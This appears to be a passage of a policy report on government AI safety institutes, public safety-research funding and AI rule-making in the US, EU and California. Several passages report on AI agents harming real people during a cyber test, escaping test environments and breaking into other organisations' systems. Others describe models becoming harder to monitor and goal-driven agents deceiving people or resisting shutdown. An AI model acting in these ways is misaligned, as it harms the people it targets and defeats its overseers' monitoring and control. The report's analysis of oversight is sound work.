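Bengio asked for licences in 2023, and he wanted developers to make a safety case that independent experts could check against a known standard. The United States now has licences in a sense, but a company cannot know in advance what it has to prove, and it cannot show the public that it has proved it. The arrangement may still have kept dangerous abilities away from criminals for a few weeks, which is a benefit if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

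### Does testing depend on the companies' goodwill?

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the voluntary approach could work for a while. But he wrote that if companies can choose whether to show the government what are in effect cyber weapons, security depends on "the judgment and goodwill of a few companies". Events long before 2026 supported this worry, since most of the developers that promised at Bletchley to give the British institute access were slow to do so.

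Defenders of voluntary testing reply that it leads to fixes before a model reaches the public, when they are cheapest and most useful. The new Fable 5 classifier partly supports this claim. Amazon found a weakness, Anthropic and the government worked together on a fix, and CAISI tested it before the model returned. But the model had already been released once, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to cooperate because the government had shut down its best product. The case shows that joint testing can work quickly, but not whether Anthropic would have moved as fast without the export controls.

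A willing company can also offer help that would be hard to require by law. In its plan for further cooperation, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, provide substantial computing power, and quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks. A company that did only what the law required might hand over a model without explaining how it worked. Voluntary agreements are worth keeping for this reason, but a legal minimum would not prevent companies from doing more.

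Voluntary testing agreements don't give governments early access to models from developers who never signed them. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only after the company had released the model's weights publicly. Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, but those did not oblige it to give the American government early access. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can add a safeguard to every copy, so testers can only warn others about the model.

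### Models that are harder to monitor

Even complete access does not guarantee a reliable result. In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Developers cannot yet ensure that AI agents always behave as intended, so they often use a second AI system to monitor the first. The monitor reads the agent's commands and, in many cases, the reasoning it writes as it works. It can block any harmful action it detects. After an incident, investigators also need these records to work out what happened. The method fails if an agent's written reasoning no longer shows what it is doing, or if its harmful actions look too much like normal ones.

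The institute had warned in May that such monitoring would probably get harder. It then tracked the relevant properties of new models in its pre-deployment tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The finding is a better argument for access than most of what companies and ministers have said about it. Researchers could follow the trend across new models because developers gave them access to the models before release, and they could publish it because the government employed them to inform the public as well as the companies. The finding is also a problem for the institutes, because a tester who sees an agent behave well has to be able to tell whether it was harmless or did harm out of sight.

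The British institute had already found agents hard to supervise. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. Its staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools a real attacker would.

The institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. Before it resumed most of its work around the start of October, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions may make some tests less realistic, because an agent without open internet access cannot show everything it would do with that access. But testers can hardly accept attacks on strangers to get a better measurement.

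### A network of ten institutes

Smaller countries cannot repeat all this work for every new model. On 21 November 2024, ten government institutes and offices met in San Francisco and founded the network that leaders had proposed at the Seoul summit. Its members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

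The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned in its mission statement to work on research, common testing methods, shared ways to interpret the results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Members would share results only "as appropriate", so none has to show the others what it learned about a particular company's model.

The members have also tested models together, including in an exercise that examined whether models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and institutes or government offices from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Australia contributed with help from researchers at universities, companies and its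 national science agency. The department does not list the United States among the participants.

Cooperation is especially useful for this kind of test. A British team can translate a dangerous request into Swahili, but Kenyan researchers are more likely to notice that the translation sounds odd, or that an answer the British team thinks is harmless would be harmful in Kenya. The participants also wanted more consistent methods, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a model is less safe in one language or the testers in that language were stricter. The members later agreed that evaluations should account for differences in language and culture, since safeguards may work differently from place to place.

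In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said the network's new name reflected its evolving priorities and stressed that trust would help people adopt AI. The change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network. The new name also describes the members' work fairly accurately, since they work on methods and do not decide together whether any model is safe enough to release.

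They completed their first guide to good practice in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside a major machine-learning conference. The guide is for third-party evaluators, people who test models they did not build. It covers how to choose a test for a given purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep records, and find errors.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises views that individual members published on questions the group had not settled. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their aims and methods but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. France's advised evaluators who are short of time to ask first what decision the test will inform and which results would change it, and then to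 start with quick tests. Singapore's discussed how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and data, as well as the model inside it. Most people encounter AI as a complete system, and the members had agreed that they should test such systems but had not settled on a method.

The guide will help a new institute avoid beginners' mistakes, but the institute will still need access to models. Most frontier developers are American, and even close allies have had to wait. Canada and Australia, both members of the network, received Anthropic's Mythos only in the week of the June executive order, about two months after the company announced it. Conner has since asked whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, most of the network's members will be able to test the leading models only after their public release.

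## What safety research have governments paid for?

Government institutes can detect that a model is dangerous, but nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable one that is reliably safe. A few governments have begun to pay outside researchers to work on this problem. The largest commitment by far is up to CAN$300 million (US$216 million) from Canada and Germany for LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025. Two British programmes, the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, have less money and divide it among more teams. Together, the three have less than a thousandth of what four American technology companies invested in 2025.

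### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Alignment research looks for ways to build AI that does what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. The institute leads the fund, and other governments, companies and charities contribute. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the charity Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's institute had joined by February 2026, when British ministers announced at the New Delhi summit that the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

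Researchers from 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, and the institute shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute, typically for three weeks, to improve its plan and budget. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the final proposals, since people who help with a proposal may want it to win. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants had to meet all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's capacity to do the work. Sixty projects, about one in thirteen of those proposed, won funding averaging roughly £450,000 each.

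The winners come from very different fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues use the economics of incentives to study which rules would make AI systems behave acceptably, and whether making a system remember or forget things changes its behavior. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a more predictable way of training AI. With today's methods, developers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach, and some may be less safe than others.

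The institute recommended that projects last between six months and two years, so many of the first ones are probably still running. Each team must deliver a final report and results such as papers, code or prototypes, and the programme can't be judged until those are available.

In February the AI Security Institute promised to open a second round in the summer, but it later announced that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to its *The Alignment Project* page. It does expect to offer other academic grants. It has also run smaller schemes, described on its *Grants* page. One supports 20 projects on risks to systems such as banks, hospitals and power grids. Another, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. A single grant can fund some useful work, but a university can hardly hire permanent staff without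 knowing when the next round will open.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that originally aimed to build autonomous AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Engineers would write a precise model of, say, a power grid, and a specification of what must never happen to it. An AI system would then control the grid and supply a proof that it stays within those limits, and separate software would check the proof. The engineers would have to trust the model, the specification and the checker, but not the AI.

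ARIA divided the work into three parts: the mathematical language and proof-checking tools, the machine learning, and trials in real industries. In June 2025 it advertised £18 million for a single team to lead the machine-learning part, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists researchers at the universities of Manchester and Kent and Tallinn University of Technology among those funded to work on theory.

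ARIA has since changed direction because frontier AI was improving so quickly. It now wants a broader set of tools for mathematical proof and plans to show their value in cybersecurity first. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Contracts for the first part did not change, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

Under the new plan, ARIA offers £2.5–3.5 million to each team that builds a cybersecurity product. AI systems will verify the product, and a red team will use AI tools to try to break into it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing. Teams can apply at any time while the call is open. ARIA reviews proposals every quarter, expects to fund only a few, and may reject them all, so it can avoid funding weak proposals just to meet a deadline.

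The new aim is easier to test, because a red team either breaks in or fails. It is also relevant to loss of control, since agents that escape from a test environment often exploit software flaws. But secure software is a more modest goal than an AI system with guaranteed behaviour. A proof also covers only what is in the specification, so it doesn't remove the difficulty Bengio described to the Senate of stating goals completely.

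### LawZero and an AI without goals

Canada has put most of its safety research money into one organisation, LawZero, which it is funding jointly with Germany. Canada's AI safety institute, which works with scientists at the research organisation CIFAR, also pledged CAN$1 million to the Alignment Project, as reported in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The joint funding for LawZero is up to 300 times that amount.

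Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 with 15 staff and US$30 million from donors. He expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The Gates Foundation then gave LawZero a grant of undisclosed size, and the Alignment Project chose it as one of its first 60 grantees. Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI cooperation in February 2026. The background notes in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mention LawZero.

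The two governments announced their funding on 16 September, a week before Bengio spoke to the Security Council. LawZero (2026) called it a commitment of "up to" CAN$300 million, though some news reports described the whole amount as already awarded. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the two countries will share the cost, but not how much each will pay. At LawZero's original rate of spending, the full amount would last almost eleven years. The money will probably run out much sooner, because LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

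LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI". Companies train most AI agents to pursue goals, which can lead the agents to deceive people or resist shutdown. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals of its own. It would study evidence, propose explanations, and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If someone asked whether a drug was safe, it would try to give an accurate probability and would have no stake in what the person did next.

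To build such a system, LawZero has to change what a model learns from its data. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and attempts to persuade. LawZero is developing a method that tracks where each piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. The model could then learn that someone made a claim without learning that the claim is true. In a second method, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little "agency", or tendency to pursue aims, as possible.

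LawZero hopes that other developers will use Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent ran a command, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause harm and block it if the probability was above a set limit. Fortin (2026) says in *ALL IN 2026* that LawZero also wants to use the technology for scientific discovery and for understanding the risks of AI.

This would improve on asking one goal-driven agent to supervise another, because the two might share the same faults. But someone still has to choose the limit. Too low a limit will block a lot of harmless work, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did, and too high a limit will let harmful actions through. Scientist AI would also have to predict the effects of agents' actions even as agents become more capable. Even if LawZero succeeds, companies may not want a guardrail that makes their products slower or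 more expensive, so governments might have to require one.

### How much of the 2023 plan exists?

LawZero resembles the secure laboratories that Bengio proposed to the Senate in 2023, but he had asked for a whole network of them.

| What Bengio proposed | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratories, ideally outside government | LawZero |
| Mostly government money | Yes for LawZero, if Canada and Germany pay most of the promised amount |
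| Work on defences against rogue AI | Scientist AI as a guardrail, and ARIA's work on secure software |
| Several laboratories that try different ideas | Partly: the Alignment Project funds 60 projects, most of them far smaller than a laboratory |
| Oversight by many countries | No: LawZero has its own board and advisory council |
| Highly secure sites that share classified results with each other | Not part of any of these programmes |

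The lack of a network matters because nobody knows which technical approach will work. Canada and Germany have committed a large sum to one approach, LawZero's, while the Alignment Project has given small grants to many. A sensible research policy needs both, since a small grant cannot pay for training a large model and a single laboratory may be wrong. Currently, the commitment to LawZero is about six times the size of the entire Alignment Project. Funding a second laboratory of similar size, with a different method and different leaders, would probably be more useful than doubling LawZero's budget.

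The lack of secrecy is less clearly a loss. Publishing a defence may help someone design an AI system that gets around it, but open results also let other scientists find mistakes. A classified Western network would also have fitted badly with the talks with China that Bengio wanted.

### The sums beside company spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). GovConExec puts the Alignment Project's £27 million at a little over $36 million. At the same exchange rate, Safeguarded AI's £59 million is about $79 million. With LawZero's $216 million, the total is:

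$36 million + $79 million + $216 million = $331 million

$331 million ÷ $410 billion ≈ 0.08%

The four companies therefore invested about $1,240 for each dollar in the three programmes' budgets.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. The companies' figure is for a single year, while the research money covers several. The companies spent mostly on data centres and equipment, some of which have nothing to do with AI, whereas research grants pay largely for people. The public total also leaves out the staff of government testing institutes and smaller grant schemes, and it includes some money from companies. It would be better to compare public spending on safety with what AI developers spend on their own safety research.

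Even if governments were really spending ten times as much, the share would still be below 1%. Public research is tiny beside the industry it is supposed to make safe. Because the figures compare research with construction, we can't use them to measure exactly how far governments are from the third of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues requested in 2023.

### Who decides what gets studied?

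OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. All four companies would benefit from some findings more than others. Each would presumably welcome an inexpensive technique for making its models behave as intended, but not proof that it shouldn't build its next model. The trade publication Capacity reported that the new corporate funding arrived "amid questions over digital sovereignty", which concern how much a country depends on foreign technology.

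Donated computing power can influence research less visibly. The project offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. The credits usually let researchers study how a finished model answers questions, but not its internal workings or how its developer trained it, so researchers may choose questions that the available tools can answer. LawZero has also accepted donated computing resources. In July 2026 it announced a donation from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, that it needed to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI (LawZero (2026)).

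The British institute has some safeguards. It considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, keeps research sponsors off the final panel, and judges everyone by the same five criteria. Researchers own what they invent, though they must give the project a free licence to use it. But some funders may add their own scoring, and the institute sets limits on publication case by case, depending partly on who is paying. A flat rule that no company can delay or block publication of a grantee's safety findings would be much more reassuring.

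Bengio's position is also awkward because he is one of the expert advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus, and his organisation received one of its grants. Advising on research focus is different from choosing who gets grants, and few people know the subject as well as he does. The field is small, so excluding every adviser's organisation would also exclude some of the best applicants. The institute could still publish which advisers stayed out of which decisions.

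Governments that fund safety research also have economic and strategic aims. The UK government presented the Alignment Project partly as a way to increase trust in AI, speed up its adoption and keep Britain's "competitive edge". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that investing in LawZero would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". These aims can coexist with good safety research, but a government that hopes to sell more AI may lose interest in a project whose findings give reasons to slow down.

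LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from both market and government pressure. The head of Mila and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce sit on its board with Bengio, and the former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven was the first member of its advisory council. Non-profit status keeps out shareholders who want a profit, but it gives less protection against two governments that may soon provide most of the budget. It therefore matters a great deal whether those governments can stop the payments, and for what reasons.

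## How have researchers helped to write the rules?

Even if public money pays for better safety methods, companies may not use them unless a rule requires it. Legislators in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento have asked experts to help shape such rules, with very different results. The US Senate consulted more than 150 people in private meetings in 2023, but Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. The European Union had independent experts draft a detailed code that developers can follow to comply with a binding law. California's governor vetoed one safety bill, asked a small group of researchers for advice, and signed a milder bill a year later.

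### The Senate's private forums

Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Between 13 September and 6 December 2023, he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, hosted nine "AI Insight Forums". The senators moderated, and participants submitted written statements of up to five pages beforehand (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*).

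The first forum drew the most attention because of its guests, who included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders*, 2023). Several union leaders and a few researchers also attended. Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

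The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about severe risks. Its 17 participants included Bengio, Stuart Russell, a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness, and the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of it. Schumer began by giving everyone 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that AI as capable as humans would end in disaster or turn out well. Russell objected that it made little sense to forecast the outcome like the weather, because people would decide it. The first hour covered risks and the second solutions, and some participants wanted more time for solutions.

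Bengio's main proposal, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), was that the government should treat a potentially dangerous AI system as unsafe until its developer proved otherwise, as regulators do with a new drug. The developer would have to supply the proof before fully training the system and again before deploying it. Bengio warned against leaving the government to find the problems itself.

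In May 2024, a little over five months after the forum, Schumer and his three co-hosts published their conclusions in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). They encouraged companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that failed to meet "industry standards". They also asked Senate committees to develop "an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant" compulsory testing before release. This was weaker than Bengio's burden of proof, because it left other senators to work out when a test might be necessary.

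Some of the other recommendations are closer to Bengio's statement. He had proposed treating the amount of computing power used in training as a rough sign of danger, and the senators wanted committees to explore "proxy metrics" where tests could not measure a model's abilities directly. They also suggested research institutes shared with allied countries, similar to his proposed network of laboratories. But many people were making similar proposals in 2023, so the resemblance doesn't prove his statement was the source.

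The senators were much more exact about money, and wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. They took this figure from an earlier national commission, not from the forums. Most of the reactions that Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* were critical, though IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap.

Congress has since acted on narrower problems. The senators had supported considering a law against sharing intimate images without consent, and in May 2025 President Trump signed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had passed by 409 votes to 2. Brookings attributes much of the support for it to stories like that of Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make nude images of her. It was the only enacted law in a selective list of federal AI bills that the law firm Steptoe (2026)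 updated in August 2026. Tech Policy Press reported that the annual defence law passed in December 2025 also directed intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI models they use.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that included a stronger version of Bengio's idea. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft came nearly three years after the forum and followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. Those incidents probably did more to persuade senators than anything in the roadmap. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that regulation might take a while.

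### How the EU's code took shape

European legislators passed a binding law, the AI Act, before asking for help with the details. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that such models could cause across the EU. Legislators left questions such as exactly which tests to run and how secure a laboratory must be to a code of practice, which experts could write in more technical detail and update more easily than a law.

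Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The stakeholders included AI companies, academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups. The experts chaired and vice-chaired four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the chapter on safety and security. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the work on assessing risks, Bengio on technical ways to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, on how companies should organise their risk management.

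The process began with an online meeting of all participants on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each one, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in their working groups, and the chairs rewrote it. Nobody voted on the wording. Leaving it to the chairs was probably the only way to finish when a thousand people wanted incompatible things, but it gave 13 people a great deal of influence. The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

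The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Companies that sign the chapter promise to:

- write a frontier safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- assess at least four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people;
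- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that exceeds it;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by their own staff;
- send the AI Office a report that explains why each new model is safe enough to release;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul, but under the code they have to show their work to a regulator.

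Researchers' advice on outside evaluation, for example, changed on its way into the code. In their 2023 paper, Bengio and his co-authors wanted independent auditors on site from the start of a model's development. The final code requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. This requirement matters because most companies had previously decided for themselves whether to invite outside evaluators. But the evaluators need not be there from the start, and the company chooses them.

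### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

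Signing the code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, which saves paperwork. Other companies have to prove compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta is therefore not bound by the code's specific promises, but it must still obey the Act.

The duties began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes to it and have it taken off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027.

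The Commission also opened channels for complaints from the public, from businesses that build on other companies' models, and from whistleblowers (Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Checking these complaints will take staff, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, would not tell Euractiv which companies had received them. In October she said the Office had asked about security, the monitoring of how people use models, and external evaluation. A regulator could now ask companies about a provision that researchers had first requested.

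The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that a company puts on the market, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the experts' careful rules for loss of control may not cover a company that loses control of a model in its own laboratory.

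### A panel that can raise the alarm

The AI Act also gives scientists a continuing role after the code is finished. It created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office on how to test models and judge their risks, and the Office can appoint panel members to help evaluate a particular model.

The panel's most unusual power is the "qualified alert". Its members can send one if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should count as carrying systemic risk although its developer has not declared it. They must describe the facts and give their reasons. The AI Office may then use its powers to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if the panel needs it for its work.

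Neither Bengio's Safety Report group nor the UN panel can do anything similar. Both can publish a warning and hope that a government acts on it. The European panel can send its warning to an office that can inspect the company's files, though the office doesn't have to act. The panel's members can also only raise an alert about what they can find out, and a company's most dangerous model may be one that nobody outside the company has seen.

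### California's second attempt

Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so a state law there can affect the whole industry. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

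Researchers disagreed publicly about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a pioneer of computer vision, argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and developers who share their models openly. Ng, LeCun, Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Anthropic criticised the first version but, after amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

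Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security, because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on better evidence and asked three experts to help develop them: Li; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Supporters of the bill had reason to be suspicious, because Li had opposed it and Newsom was now asking her to advise on its replacement.

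The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. One of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, was also a vice-chair for the European code. The group did not endorse or oppose any bill, but its advice was less friendly to the industry than Li's position might have suggested. It wanted companies to be more open about their safety practices and outsiders to be able to check what they disclosed.

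Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first consisted mainly of protections for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing centre. After the report came out, he added duties for developers. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and most of it took effect in January 2026.

| What the working group advised | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
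| More openness about safety practices | Large developers publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
| A system for reporting incidents | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for employees whose work deals with severe risks |
| Evaluation by third parties | No duty to use them, but large developers must say how far they did |
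| Legal protection for outside researchers who test models | Not included |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | A state agency reviews the definitions every year |

The rule on reporting incidents shows how the working group changed the law. SB 1047 already required developers to report incidents, but the bill's opponents had concentrated on liability and audits. The working group compared AI with fields such as aviation, where investigators learn from reported accidents. It recommended starting with a narrow set of serious harms, which developers would have to report and users could report voluntarily. SB 53 follows this closely. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can also report one. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours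 to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. From 2027, the office will publish yearly summaries without naming the companies.

The law defines an incident fairly narrowly. The definition includes loss of control of a model, but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also includes a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone could therefore fall outside the definition.

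SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in other ways. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the yearly audits and the special liability for catastrophes, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53 with the same limitation. He had a better reason to accept it this time, because the working group had found training computation useful as a first filter, preferably combined with other measures, but the lighter burden on companies probably mattered more.

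Congress may still undo this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, and the Senate draft from September would also override them. If the Senate's version passed with its power to block unsafe models, Californians would probably be better protected than they are under SB 53. If Congress passed only the suspension, the country would lose one of its few binding rules on frontier AI.

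### Did companies have too much influence?

Critics complained about privileged access in both Washington and Brussels. At the Senate's eighth forum, several participants put the chance of disaster at zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the participants with a financial interest in the answer, and was "a little surprised" that senators had invited them. The ninth forum, on national security, was more lopsided, with two civil liberties groups and one union in a group made up largely of technology and defence companies, many of which wanted the government to spend more on AI.

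In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that AI developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Most civil society groups could only attend the large online meetings, where they could vote on which questions the chairs should answer. The drafts also changed in ways that companies liked. The second draft required every company to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but in the third, the chairs moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Under the final code, companies are still supposed to look for threats to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always assess.

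The Commission openly acknowledged the companies' role. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," Virkkunen said when it came out, according to IAPP. A good argument for involving them is that outsiders do not know how long a test takes, what it costs, or which security measures would stop a company's engineers from working. Without that knowledge, the chairs could easily have demanded something impossible or useless. The AI Act lets the Commission invite all developers of general-purpose models to help draw up the code, while other groups may "support the process".

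The argument that rules need companies' consent is weaker. The chairs had reason to want signatures, because if nobody had signed the code, the AI Office would have had to judge each company from scratch. But Meta refused to sign, and the Act still applies to it. With a binding law behind them, the chairs could have accepted losing a few more signatories in exchange for stricter rules on outside evaluation. The senators had no such law, and their roadmap contained hardly any requests that companies might have refused.

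Published drafts make this kind of influence easier to detect. Anyone can compare the European drafts and see when discrimination moved to the weaker list, though not who persuaded the chairs. In California, the working group published a draft before its final report, and each version of the bill is public. Senator Chuck Schumer praised the forums because people there had talked "unvarnished", and privacy may well have made them more candid. His office published 15 written statements from participants in the eighth forum, but outsiders cannot trace what happened between Bengio's statement and the roadmap's much vaguer request to the committees.

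Companies also keep their access after the drafting ends. Those that signed the European code meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it and can raise practical problems before these become violations. Civil society groups and independent researchers have no equivalent access, so the scientific panel will have to provide much of the outside scrutiny.

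## Do Chinese and Western scientists and governments talk to each other about AI risk?

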